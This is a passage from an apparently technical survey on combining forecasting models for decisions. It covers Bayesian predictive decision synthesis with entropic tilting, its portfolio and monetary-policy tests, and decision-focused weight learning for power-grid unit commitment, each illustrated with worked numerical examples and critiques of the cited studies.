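Gibbs weights depend only on past results, so two models with equally good records get the same weight, even if one predicts a much better result than the other from the action it recommends for the coming week. Bayesian predictive decision synthesis (BPDS) also uses these predictions. In *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, Tallman and West (2023) start with weights based on past performance and shift them slightly towards the models whose recommended actions should do better next time.

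BPDS grew out of Bayesian predictive synthesis, a framework in which the decision-maker treats the models' forecasts as evidence and decides how to combine them. One version gives the combined forecast

$$f(y)\ \propto\ \sum_j w_j\,\alpha_j(y)\,p_j(y),$$

where the positive function $\alpha_j(y)$ can give a model more influence over some outcomes than others. A manager might trust one model about surges in demand and another about slumps. If every $\alpha_j(y)$ equals 1, the result is an ordinary linear pool. Johnson and West, in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools* (2018), leave the choice of these functions to the decision-maker and do not claim to have found an ideal form. In BPDS, the functions follow from the decision. Martin and colleagues, in their 2023 review, place both methods among those that do not rely on any model being correct.

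### The method step by step

In the delivery-van example, booking the van costs £60, and going without it costs £200 in a busy week. Suppose model 1 forecasts a 10% chance of a busy week and model 2 forecasts a 60% chance.

1. Set initial weights from past performance, for example with BMA or Gibbs weights. Here the two records are equally good, so each model gets 0.5. The pooled chance of a busy week is 35%, which is above the 30% threshold, so an ordinary pool favours booking.
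2. Find the action $a_j$ that each model would recommend on its own. Model 1 recommends not booking and model 2 recommends booking.
3. Score each of these actions under every possible outcome. In hundreds of pounds, model 1's action scores 0 in a quiet week and −2 in a busy one. Model 2's action scores −0.6 either way.
4. Average the scores over models and outcomes. Model 1 expects its action to cost £20 and model 2 expects its action to cost £60, so the initial expected cost is £40.
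5. Choose a slightly better target, such as £38.
6. Change the probabilities of the models and outcomes as little as possible, so that the expected cost meets the target. This step is entropic tilting.
7. Choose the final action under the tilted forecast.

The £40 in step 4 is the average of each model's expected cost for the action it recommends. Under the initial pool, the expected cost is £60 for booking and £70 for not booking, so the £40 is not the expected cost of either action.

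### Entropic tilting

Let $p(y,j)=w_j\,p_j(y)$ be the initial joint probability of model $j$ and outcome $y$. The tilted distribution $f(y,j)$ minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_{j}\sum_y f(y,j)\,\log\frac{f(y,j)}{p(y,j)}$$

subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to one, and the expected score equals the target $m$. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, solve this with Lagrange multipliers. With a multiplier $\tau$ for the target and $\lambda$ for the sum, setting the derivative for each $f(y,j)$ to zero gives

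$$\log\frac{f(y,j)}{p(y,j)}+1-\tau s_j(y)-\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(y,j)\ \propto\ w_j\,p_j(y)\,e^{\tau s_j(y)}.$$

So $\alpha_j(y)=e^{\tau s_j(y)}$. Each model-outcome pair gains probability if the model's action would do well in that outcome and loses it if the action would do badly. The table shows the result for the £38 target and a much more ambitious £30 target.

| | Cost of the model's action | Initial | Target £38 | Target £30 |
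|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, quiet week | £0 | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.546 |
| Model 1, busy week | £200 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| Model 2, quiet week | £60 | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Model 2, busy week | £60 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.260 |
| **Value of τ** | | 0 | 0.094 | 0.559 |
| **Weight on model 1** | | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| **Chance of a busy week** | | 35% | 34% | 28% |
| **Best action** | | book | book | do not book |

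The tilt changes both the weights and the forecasts themselves. If $g_j=\int e^{\tau s_j(y)}p_j(y)\,dy$ is the average multiplier for model $j$, then

$$\tilde w_j\ \propto\ w_j\,g_j,\qquad f_j(y)=\frac{e^{\tau s_j(y)}\,p_j(y)}{g_j}.$$

With the £30 target, model 1's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and its forecast probability of a busy week falls from 10% to 3.5%. Model 2's forecast stays the same because its action costs £60 whatever happens.

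The expected score rises steadily with $\tau$, so a simple search can find the right value. For small improvements, $\tau$ is approximately the improvement divided by the variance of the initial score. In the example, this gives $0.02/0.22=0.091$, close to the exact value of 0.094. When outcomes are continuous, the forecaster draws simulated outcomes from each model and reweights the draws.

Tallman and West also prove that requiring *at least* the target score gives the same answer as requiring exactly that score, because a higher expected score would need a larger change. They call this relaxed entropic tilting. Sometimes there is no solution. No tilt can bring the shop's expected cost below zero, since no outcome has a negative cost. With very heavy-tailed forecasts and an unbounded score, the multiplier $e^{\tau s_j(y)}$ can grow so fast that the total probability becomes infinite. A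 bounded score avoids this second problem.

### Several goals, and two meanings of τ

An investor usually wants a high return and a low risk. BPDS handles both goals with a vector of scores $\mathbf s_j$, a target for each score, and a vector $\boldsymbol\tau$ with one entry per goal. The multiplier becomes $\exp(\boldsymbol\tau'\mathbf s_j)$, where $\boldsymbol\tau'\mathbf s_j$ is the sum of the scores weighted by the entries of $\boldsymbol\tau$. For the final decision, Tallman and West suggest taking the action with the highest expected value of this sum.

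Suppose a portfolio's forecast daily return $r$ is normal, with a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%. The two scores are $r$ and $-(r-0.1)^2/2$, so the second penalises returns far from 0.1%. The investor asks for a 5% higher expected return and a 10% smaller expected squared deviation. The solution is $\boldsymbol\tau=(0.0056,\,0.111)$, which gives a tilted forecast with a mean of 0.105% and a standard deviation of 0.95%. The slightly higher mean and smaller standard deviation come from the investor's targets, without any new data.

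This vector differs from the learning rate in Gibbs weights, although both are written τ. A forecaster chooses the learning rate, which multiplies past scores and changes only the weights. In BPDS the target determines $\boldsymbol\tau$, which multiplies scores for outcomes that have not happened yet and changes the forecasts as well. The forecaster has to solve for $\boldsymbol\tau$ again each period.

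West (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis Unqualified*, shows that the two are nevertheless closely related. Suppose someone wants the distribution closest to their prior whose expected utility, given the data, reaches a target. Relaxed entropic tilting then produces the Gibbs update, and the target determines the learning rate. A manager could therefore choose a target in pounds instead of a learning rate, which has no natural scale. This offers an answer to the question Bissiri and colleagues left open, though the manager still has to choose the target.

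West uses the result to argue that such updates belong to ordinary Bayesian decision analysis and need no new "post-Bayesian" theory. He contrasts this view with a 2026 paper in which McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that loss-based updates agree with Bayes' theorem only when the loss is a log likelihood. Both positions can be right, because West's justification comes from the decision-maker's targets rather than from Bayes' theorem.

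### A wide baseline in case every model is poor

BPDS adds a baseline forecast $p_0$ to the pool, with a small initial weight $w_0$. Tallman and West give it the same centre as the initial pool but multiply the variance by about 7.4, so that it covers outcomes to which the other models give almost no probability.

The equally weighted pool of the shop's first two models, N(100, 10²) and N(120, 10²), has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 14.1. A normal baseline built this way would have a standard deviation of 38.5. If the shop sells 150 units in a week, the baseline's density at that value is about 27 times the pool's. With BMA-style updating, that one week raises the baseline's weight from 0.05 to 0.59. A sudden rise in the baseline's weight is therefore also a warning that the other models are failing.

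Tilting can weaken this protection. A wide forecast implies large expected deviations, so a score that penalises risk tends to reduce the baseline's weight. This happened in Tallman and West's portfolio study, where the baseline mostly had little weight even in early 2009, when all the models were doing fairly badly.

### Does tilting reward over-optimistic models?

In the van example, model 1 gained weight because its expected cost was only £20, which followed from the low probability it gave to busy weeks. The £30 target leads the manager to cancel the van. If model 2 is right and 60% of weeks are busy, cancelling doubles the expected cost from £60 to £120. The tilting step doesn't check whether a model's optimistic forecast is justified.

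A result in Watson and Holmes's *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) makes the concern more precise. They show that, among all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler distance $C$ of a given model, the one with the highest expected loss multiplies the original density by $e^{\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is positive and grows with $C$. The one with the lowest expected loss multiplies it by $e^{-\lambda L}$. Since a score is a loss with the sign reversed, BPDS with a single score selects exactly this lowest-loss distribution. Watson and Holmes used both extremes to see whether an action would still look best if the model were somewhat wrong, whereas BPDS uses only the favourable one.

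Tallman and West reply that the initial weights guard against ambitious but unrealistic models, because such models will have poor records. The van example supports this when the models have a record. Suppose the manager starts with equal weights, uses BMA, and sees two busy weeks and one quiet one. Model 1's weight drops to 0.06. Tilting towards a 5% lower expected cost then raises it only to 0.09, and the chance of a busy week falls from 57% to 55%. Tilting towards a 25% lower expected cost, the same percentage reduction that led the manager to cancel the van before, lowers the chance to 43%, and the manager still books.

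But the reply covers only the weights. Tilting also changes each model's forecast, even when that model has a good record. If the initial pool happened to be the true distribution, tilting could only do harm or make no difference. It can help only when the initial pool is wrong and the tilt happens to move the action in a better direction. Tallman and West regard the initial pool as one chosen model among many, and claim only that small changes to it may improve decisions.

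A decision-maker can also tilt towards a target below the initial expected utility. West calls such targets bearish and those above it bullish, and credits the bearish idea to work on monetary policy. For the van, a pessimistic target of £56 raises the chance of a busy week from 35% to 44%. This fits the worst-case reasoning of Watson and Holmes and would suit a shop that fears late deliveries more than it values small savings.

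### A simulated control problem

Tallman and West first tested BPDS on a simplified version of a central bank's problem. The decision-maker sets a control $a$, such as an interest rate, to bring an outcome $y$ close to 1, but also wants to keep the control close to its current value of 1. They simulated ten observations from

$$y=0.7+1.2\,a-0.9\,z_1+\text{noise},$$

where $z_1$ is a known background variable. They then fitted three regressions. The first used only $a$, the second added $z_1$, and the third also added an irrelevant variable. The initial weights were equal, and the target was the best expected score that any model, including the baseline, had for its own recommended setting.

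In this problem the forecast of $y$ depends on the action, so BPDS needs a separate τ for each candidate setting. The table shows the loss from each choice, calculated from the equation that generated the data. The last two rows show the loss from two further settings, calculated the same way.

| Method | Chosen setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on $a$ only | 0.97 | 1.60 |
| Regression on $a$ and $z_1$ | 1.09 | 1.14 |
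| Regression with the irrelevant variable | 1.14 | 3.26 |
| Baseline | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| BMA | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| Equal weights | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| BPDS | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| *No change* | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| *Best possible* | 1.04 | 0.41 |

BMA gave about 95% of the weight to the second regression, which has the right variables, and still did worse than making no change. With ten observations, even the right regression has badly estimated coefficients. The fairest comparison for BPDS is with equal weights, since BPDS started from them, and tilting reduced the loss from 0.58 to 0.47.

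However, Tallman and West report results for one simulated data set, not an average over repeated simulations, so the difference could easily be luck. The set-up also suits BPDS, because the ideal setting happened to be close to the current value and BPDS chose a setting closer to that value than the other pools did.

### Portfolios of currencies and stock indexes

Their second test used daily prices of 13 assets, a mix of currencies and market indexes. The training data ran from August 2000 to the end of 2008, and the test covered 325 trading days from January 2009 to March 2010. The three forecasting models differed in how quickly they adapted to changes in volatility. Each was paired with two strategies, one aiming for a return of 0.05% a day and the other for 0.15%, making six model-strategy pairs. Each pair's recommended portfolio was the one with the lowest predicted variance for its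 return target.

The scores and targets were the same as in the normal example above: a 5% higher expected return and a 10% smaller expected squared deviation from 0.1%. Tallman and West also required the first entry of $\boldsymbol\tau$ to be positive and less than a tenth of the second. The initial weights were Gibbs weights with a discount of 0.95 and the previous day's $\boldsymbol\tau$ in place of the learning rate.

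All the methods did poorly at first, as the recession was ending. Once markets recovered, BPDS earned clearly more than BMA and finished with a higher Sharpe ratio. The initial Gibbs weights, used without tilting, ended below BMA. Tallman and West attribute this to the limits on $\boldsymbol\tau$, which kept its values so small that models with good records received little extra weight. The result is weak evidence against rewarding past utility, since nobody chose the learning rate for that purpose.

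The comparison with BMA is hard to interpret for a different reason. BMA weights depend only on forecasts, so two strategies that used the same forecasting model got equal weight, and the BMA portfolio always had a target return of 0.1% a day. The BPDS portfolio's target was 0.1% plus the ratio of the two entries of $\boldsymbol\tau$, which mostly stayed near its limit of 0.1. Its target was therefore nearly twice as high, in a rising market. Tallman and West also name a bet against the euro in late 2009, during the euro-zone debt crisis, as a main source of the extra gains. One successful bet over 15 months is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

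In a follow-up study, *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios*, Tallman and West (2024) examined the return target directly, using nine currencies and a 2019–2021 test period. From 27 model-strategy pairs, they kept seven based on their Sharpe ratios and how little their returns overlapped in 2015–2018. In the first analysis, BPDS beat BMA for every combination of score targets they tried. But BMA did about as well as BPDS when they doubled its usual return target. They conclude that most of the gain came from the higher return target and less from the tilting.

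They then set the score targets in standard deviations, which put both improvements on the same scale, because percentages can mislead when scores have different scales. In the normal example, a 5% higher expected return shifts the first score by only 0.005 standard deviations, while a 10% smaller squared deviation shifts the second by 0.07. The first version of this rule did far better than BMA, but its target return was unrealistic, at nearly 0.35% a day. A second version gave more emphasis to risk, enough to keep the average rise in the return target to 0.05 or 0.10 percentage points in the initial test data. The table shows its Sharpe ratios for one-day portfolios when the rule is set for a 5% higher expected return.

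| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 2.17 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| BPDS, return target up by 0.05 on average | 2.19 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| BPDS, return target up by 0.10 on average | 2.14 | 0.16 | 2.33 |

After adjusting for risk, BPDS had no clear advantage in 2019 or 2020, and nearly all of its lead came from 2021. The table compares BPDS with ordinary BMA, not with the version that had the doubled return target, so readers can't separate the effect of tilting from the effect of the higher target.

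Portfolios built from five-day forecasts generally did worse than those built from one-day forecasts. Tallman and West mainly blame the initial weights, which came from discounted BMA and so favored models that were accurate one day ahead. Tilting made only small changes, so it could not make up for initial weights based on the wrong horizon.

### Interest rates

Monetary policy is a harder case, because the interest rate is both the action and something the models forecast. Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy*, combined two models of the US economy. The smaller one included output, prices and the interest rate, and the larger one added investment, stock prices and a measure of credit risk. For every quarter from 1992 to 2022, they used each model to derive a recommended path of interest rates for the next eight quarters. The utility function penalised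 inflation away from 2%, growth away from 2.5%, and large changes in the rate. BPDS used 16 scores, one for inflation and one for growth in each of the eight quarters.

The weights also depended on the path under consideration. A model lost weight for a path to which it assigned a low probability, which favoured modest changes in policy. This addresses the Lucas critique, a standard worry that such models fail when policy changes sharply, because people change their behaviour and relationships found in past data stop holding.

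BPDS and BMA gave similar recommendations after 2014 but often differed before then. BMA recommended huge rate cuts at the start of the financial crisis and consistently recommended increases afterwards. BPDS recommended cuts that were at first faster than the Federal Reserve's and, by 2010, similar to them. BPDS was also closer to the Federal Reserve's decisions from 2003 until the crisis. Chernis and colleagues find its advice more sensible and less extreme, but note that past policy was not necessarily good, so agreement with it is limited evidence that the advice was good.

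They report that BPDS had a higher expected utility than BMA in virtually every quarter. This does not show that the rates it recommended would have worked better, because each expected utility came from the method's own forecasts, and BPDS tilts its forecasts towards outcomes with high scores. BMA's forecasts were also wider for much of the period, and squared penalties lower the expected utility of a wide forecast. Nobody can observe what inflation would have been under the recommended rates.

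Tilting had little effect on the weights in this study. Most of the difference from BMA's weights arose before tilting, from the discounted initial weights and from judging how plausible each path was. BPDS favoured the smaller model for much of the period, while BMA gave nearly all its weight to the larger one once the crisis began.

### Choosing the target and the baseline

The studies use several rules for setting the target, and no theory establishes which is best. Tallman and West recommend aiming for small improvements, since a large one discards much of the information in the initial pool. They would rather set a target than the distance $C$ of Watson and Holmes, because a decision-maker can interpret a target in pounds or percentage returns. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) makes a similar complaint about $C$,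 describing Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods as "rather abstract objects". But the second portfolio study showed that even an easily stated target can have unexpected effects.

Chernis and colleagues use the effective sample size to check whether their targets are realistic. If a forecaster draws $N$ simulated outcomes from the initial pool and gives draw $i$ the normalised weight $v_i\propto e^{\boldsymbol\tau'\mathbf s}$, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i v_i^2$. It equals $N$ without tilting and falls as the tilt gets stronger. In their study it stayed between 90% and 95% of $N$ until the COVID recession, when a sharp drop showed that the targets had become unrealistic.

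This check can miss a harmful tilt. In the van example, the £30 target has an effective sample size of about 95%, yet it reverses the decision and doubles the cost if model 2 is right. When the initial pool is close to the point where the best action changes, a small tilt is enough to change it. It would be safer to also check whether the final action changes and what it would cost under each model.

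Analysts must also use judgement in setting up the baseline. Tallman and West multiplied the variance by 7.4 in the 2023 study and let past scores determine the baseline's initial weight in the portfolio example. Chernis and colleagues multiplied it by 2 and fixed the initial weight at 0.1. Tallman and West leave the effect of these choices to future research. They also note that BPDS does not yet account for nearly identical models, which can together receive too much weight.

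### Combining actions instead of forecasts

Kato (2024), in *General Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, objects to the whole design. BPDS first builds a combined forecast and then looks for an action, and Kato argues that one should not solve a more general problem on the way to the one that matters. His method averages the models' recommended actions directly. Each model supplies an action and a predictive distribution $h_j$ for the loss $z_j$ that the action will cause. The method then gives each set of weights $w$ a plausibility proportional to

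$$\int\exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j z_j\Big)\prod_j h_j(z_j)\,dz_1\cdots dz_J,$$

so weights with a low expected loss get more support. A version for time series lets the weights drift from month to month.

This works for portfolios, because the average of two portfolios is also a portfolio and its return is the average of their returns. It suits a yes-or-no choice such as booking a van less well, because the manager would have to treat the average as a probability and book at random with that probability. The formula also has no learning rate, so the weights depend on the units of the losses.

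The method also has the optimism problem, because it relies on each model's own forecast of its losses. Kato tested it on ten US and ten Japanese stocks from 2012 to 2019, with five simple forecasting methods and no trading costs. He reports relatively high and stable cumulative returns but says the method was not the best of those he compared. The comparison included portfolios based on the older Bayesian predictive synthesis but not BPDS, so it does not show whether skipping the combined forecast leads to better decisions.

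## How are weights learned when the decision is itself an optimisation problem?

A shop's best order is a quantile of demand, but many decisions have no such simple rule. Large power stations take hours to start, so each day a grid operator uses a forecast to decide which stations will run in each hour of the next day. Finding the cheapest schedule, a problem called unit commitment, requires optimisation software. The next day, the operator pays to correct for forecast errors by adjusting stations, buying emergency power or, at worst, cutting off customers.

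### The nested problem

Suppose one power station is already running and can supply up to 100 megawatts (MW). A second can add up to 50 MW, but the operator must decide a day ahead whether to start it. Starting it costs $1,000, and its power then costs $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Emergency power costs $200 per MWh. The schedule must cover the forecast net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, so the operator starts the second station whenever the forecast for the peak hour is above 100 MW. Two providers forecast the net load for that hour.

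| | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Actual net load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 90 MW | 120 MW | 110 MW |
| Day 2 | 94 MW | 104 MW | 98 MW |

If provider 1 has weight $w$, the combined forecast is $120-30w$ on day 1 and $104-10w$ on day 2. The next table shows the cost for each range of weights, excluding the first station's fuel.

| Weight on provider 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
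| Below 0.40 | start, $1,300 | start, $1,000 | $1,150 |
| 0.40 to 0.67 | start, $1,300 | do not start, $0 | $650 |
| Above 0.67 | do not start, $2,000 | do not start, $0 | $1,000 |

Minimising squared error gives provider 1 a weight of 0.36, which leads the operator to start the second station on both days. A slightly higher weight would save $500 a day.

In general, let $f_{j,t}$ be provider $j$'s forecast for day $t$, $C(a)$ the planned cost of schedule $a$, and $R(a,y)$ the cost of correcting it when the net load turns out to be $y$. The weights solve

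$$\min_w\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[C(a_t)+R(a_t,y_t)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad a_t\in\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal A(\hat y_t)}C(a),\qquad \hat y_t=\sum_j w_jf_{j,t}.$$

The set $\mathcal A(\hat y_t)$ contains every schedule that covers the combined forecast and stays within the limits of the stations and power lines. The outer level optimises the weights, and the inner level optimises the schedule, which the operator must fix before seeing $y_t$.

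Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2025), in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment*, use this version with point forecasts because they think grid operators are unlikely to adopt probabilistic scheduling soon. The operator can keep the existing software and give it a forecast biased in a useful direction. Stratigakos and colleagues combine predictive distributions instead, so their inner level minimises the expected cost under the pooled distribution.

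### Why the search is hard

Most methods for fitting weights follow the slope of the objective downhill. In the two-station example, the slope is zero everywhere except at 0.40 and 0.67, where the cost jumps. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty for discrete decisions in general, where small changes in a forecast can flip the decision, so the gradient (the slope in every direction) is either zero or undefined.

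With two providers, the operator could try every weight in steps of 0.01. This means simulating a year 101 times, or about 37,000 daily schedules. With ten providers, even steps of 0.1 give 92,378 combinations of weights, and each requires a year of daily schedules.

### Replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions

If the inner problem is smooth and convex, one can replace "choose the cheapest action" with equations that only the cheapest action satisfies. For the newsvendor, the equation is $F(a)=\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the critical ratio. If the shop's storeroom holds at most $\bar a$ units, the conditions become

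$$(c_o+c_u)\,F(a)-c_u+\nu=0,\qquad \nu\ge0,\qquad a\le\bar a,\qquad \nu\,(\bar a-a)=0.$$

Here $\nu$ is the value of one more unit of space. The last equation means either the storeroom is full or extra space is worth nothing. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and they turn the two levels into a single problem, so software can solve for the weights and actions together.

Either-or conditions like the last one are hard for optimisation software. One remedy is to allow the product $\nu(\bar a-a)$ to be slightly above zero, and another is to add a yes-or-no variable that selects which factor must be zero. A grid has such conditions for every station, line and hour of every training day, so the combined problem soon becomes too large to solve.

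The KKT conditions also do not apply directly to yes-or-no choices such as starting a station. The usual solution is to relax the problem so that the software can start a fraction of a station for the same fraction of the cost. In the two-station example, the relaxed cost falls smoothly until provider 1's weight reaches 0.33 and then rises. But the real operator cannot start part of a station, and at that weight would start the whole station on both days, at $1,150 a day. The distortion may be much smaller with many stations and days, and Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth got their lowest cost from a relaxed version.

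### Differentiating through the decision

A differentiable optimisation layer solves the inner problem and also calculates how the solution would change if the weights changed slightly. The technique comes from decision-focused learning, in which researchers train a single forecasting model on the cost of the resulting decisions. Let $g(a,w)$ be the slope of the expected loss with respect to the action. At the best action, $g$ is zero, and it must stay zero when the weights change, so

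$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial w_j}=-\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_j}.$$

We can apply this to the earlier shop with a critical ratio of 0.95 and models A, N(100, 10²), and B, N(110, 20²). If $w$ is the weight on model A, the formula becomes

$$\frac{da^*}{dw}=-\frac{F_A(a^*)-F_B(a^*)}{p_w(a^*)}.$$

With equal weights the order is 135.7 units. At that level $F_A$ is 0.9998, $F_B$ is 0.9002 and the pool's density is 0.0044, so the derivative is about −22.6. Moving 0.01 of weight to model A lowers the order by about 0.23 units.

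The chain rule then gives the effect on cost. When demand is below the order, ordering one unit less saves 1, so the slope of the cost with respect to $w$ is −22.6. When demand is above the order, ordering one unit less costs 19, so the slope is +429. The average slope over the true demand distribution is −5.7, so the algorithm moves weight towards model A. It then solves for the new order, recalculates the slope and repeats until the slope is zero, which happens at a weight of 0.61.

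The method needs an action that responds smoothly to the forecast. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, show that the derivative of the action with respect to the forecast is zero whenever the action is at a limit, such as full capacity, because a small change in the forecast does not change the action. Days when this happens contribute nothing to the fitting, even if the decision was expensive.

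### Weighting by past decisions

Gibbs weights based on decision costs avoid the nested search because they require solving the inner problem only once for each model and past day. They work for any decision problem the software can solve, including those with yes-or-no choices.

But scoring the models one at a time can miss a good mix. In the two-station example, relying on provider 1 alone costs $1,000 a day and relying on provider 2 alone costs $1,150. If those costs persisted, Gibbs weights without discounting would eventually put all the weight on provider 1, even though a mix costs only $650. Weights inversely proportional to cost would give provider 1 a weight of 0.53, which is inside the best range, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

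### Solving one day at a time

Progressive hedging splits the problem by day. Each day $t$ gets its own weights $w_t$, and the algorithm gradually makes them agree. Let $K_t(w_t)$ be the cost of day $t$ and $\bar w$ the average of the daily weights. In every round, the algorithm solves

$$\min_{w_t}\ K_t(w_t)+\mu_t'w_t+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w_t-\bar w\rVert^2$$

separately for each day, recalculates $\bar w$, and adds $\rho\,(w_t-\bar w)$ to $\mu_t$. The squared term penalises distance from the average. The term with $\mu_t$ is a charge that builds up as long as a day's weights stay on one side of the average.

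For example, let the cost be $100(w-0.2)^2$ on one day and $300(w-0.8)^2$ on another. The best weights for the two days are 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.50. But an error of the same size costs three times as much on the second day, so the best common weight is 0.65. With $\rho=200$, the algorithm moves towards 0.65 as follows.

| Round | Weight for day 1 | Weight for day 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
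| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The daily problems are small, and many computers can solve them at the same time. If the costs are convex, the algorithm finds the best common weights. With yes-or-no choices, it often finds good solutions but may not find the best one.

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth also simplify each day's problem by requiring the schedule to cover the combined forecast but not to be the cheapest one that does. The training software can therefore choose among these schedules using the actual net load, which the real operator cannot do. In the two-station example, a weight of 0.8 gives a forecast of 96 MW on day 1, and the real operator leaves the second station off and pays $2,000. In the simplified problem, the software can start that station anyway and record a cost of $1,300. Weights above 0.67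 would then appear to cost $650 a day when they actually cost $1,000. The simplification makes large problems solvable, but the resulting weights need testing on the operator's real procedure.

### Pools for solar trading and wind scheduling

Stratigakos and colleagues propose two ways to learn a linear pool's weights from decision costs. One uses gradients from differentiable optimisation layers, and the other weights the models by their performance. They test both on trading solar power and on scheduling a grid with uncertain wind output.

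The trading problem resembles the newsvendor's. A producer promises an amount of electricity in advance and pays a penalty for delivering more or less. If a surplus costs $5 per MWh and a shortfall costs $15, the best offer is the 25% quantile of output, since $5/(5+15)=0.25$. Grid scheduling has no such formula, because the cost of an error depends on which stations are running and how quickly they can respond.

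In these tests, the decision-focused pools had lower expected costs than well-established combination methods. Weights fitted to forecast quality did not always lead to better decisions. The most consistent results came from an objective that included both cost and accuracy, which improved the decisions and the forecasts together. With the CRPS as the accuracy score, such an objective is

$$\min_w\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[L\big(a_t^*(w),y_t\big)+\kappa\,\mathrm{CRPS}(p_{w,t},y_t)\Big],$$

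where $\kappa$ sets how much accuracy counts. (Other methods keep the goals separate and look for the best trade-offs between them.)

This can help partly because many weights often lead to the same decision. In the earlier van example, every weight on model 1 below 0.79 had the same cost over ten weeks. A search based on cost alone could return 0, which ignores model 1, or 0.78, which is just below the point where the decision changes. Adding even a small multiple of the CRPS to the cost selects 0.57. The CRPS also varies with the weights on every day, including days when the action is at a limit, so the fitted weights depend less on a few expensive days.

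Raeth and Ludwig also give a theoretical reason. A decision cost is usually not strictly proper, but adding any positive amount of a strictly proper score makes the total strictly proper. In a simulation, they trained a single model on decision cost alone, and its actions stayed good but its predictive distribution degenerated. This risk is smaller for a linear pool, which can only mix the distributions it receives.

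Their wind-power test also shows that the benefit can be concentrated in a small part of the data. The operator of an offshore wind farm had to promise an output level. Turbines shut down in very strong winds, which made up about 5% of observations. When decision cost made up 90% of the objective, the cost in and near this range fell by 11% and the accuracy score improved by 12%. Forecasts became slightly worse at the wind speeds where turbines run at full output, and the average cost over all days hardly changed.

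But accuracy is not always a good tie-breaker. In the two-station example, a small penalty on squared error would move provider 1's weight to 0.40, the edge of the best range. A slightly different forecast on day 2 would then lead the operator to start an unneeded station.

### A year of unit commitment

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth tested their method on a standard 24-node power grid model, to which they added six 400 MW wind farms. Two weather models supplied the wind forecasts, and demand was known. Cutting off customers cost $25,000 per MWh.

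They first fitted the weights to one month of data. The single-level problem took 18 hours to solve with yes-or-no variables for the either-or conditions, and 39 minutes with the smoother remedy. Progressive hedging took 36 minutes. All the methods gave provider 1 a weight between 0.46 and 0.47. When tested over a year, their weights saved 0.1% to 0.2% compared with equal weights.

A full year of training data was too large for the single-level approach. Progressive hedging took just over seven hours with ordinary yes-or-no station choices. A faster version that re-solves only the third of days furthest from the average took 66 minutes. The table lists the resulting weights in order, with the average daily cost.

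| How the weights were set | Weight on provider 1 | Daily cost | Difference from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision cost, no network limits | 0.453 | $1,816,795 | +$2,139 |
| Inverse forecast error | 0.483 | $1,840,149 | +$25,493 |
| Decision cost, no network limits, faster version | 0.488 | $1,820,322 | +$5,666 |
| Decision cost, relaxed station choices | 0.495 | $1,805,192 | −$9,464 |
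| Decision cost, relaxed station choices, faster version | 0.498 | $1,805,590 | −$9,066 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | $1,814,656 | – |
| Decision cost, faster version | 0.501 | $1,805,905 | −$8,751 |
| Decision cost | 0.502 | $1,806,985 | −$7,671 |

The main comparison is between the decision-focused weights in the last row and the weights based on inverse forecast error, which use each provider's root mean squared error. The decision-focused weights reduced the schedule's daily cost by $33,164, or 1.8%, even though their combined forecast had a slightly larger error, at 0.382 compared with 0.379.

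But equal weights alone achieve about three quarters of that saving, since they cost $25,493 less than the error-based weights. The decision-focused weights saved only 0.4% compared with equal weights, or 0.5% with relaxed station choices. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth trained on all the available data and describe no separate test year. They also chose the penalty $\rho$ by its testing cost. Both choices could make the savings look larger than those an operator would get in a new year.

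They then applied the faster, relaxed version to a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 nodes. Fitting the weights to a full year of data took about 20 hours and saved 0.5% compared with equal weights. With one month of data the saving was 1.0%, but provider 1's weight fell from 0.643 to 0.002. Such a large change suggests a month is too short to learn stable weights for this grid.

### Tiny changes in weight, large changes in cost

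In the 24-node test, combinations with nearly the same weights have different costs. Raising provider 1's weight from 0.498 to 0.500 adds about $9,000 a day, and raising it further to 0.501 removes almost all of that increase. The error-based weight of 0.483 gives the most expensive combination in the table, while a weight of 0.453, which is further from equal weights, costs $23,000 less.

Some jumps are expected because a small change in the forecast can change which stations run. A few large jumps could dominate the yearly result, even though many small ones may average out. At $25,000 per MWh, a difference of $9,000 a day corresponds to about 130 MWh of lost supply over a year, which the six wind farms produce in just over three minutes at full output. A few hours with supply cuts could therefore explain the entire advantage over equal weights, though the published totals do not separate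 the cost of supply cuts from other costs.

The scheduling software may add to the effect. Such programs usually stop once a schedule is close enough to the cheapest, and two schedules with nearly the same planned cost can perform very differently the next day.

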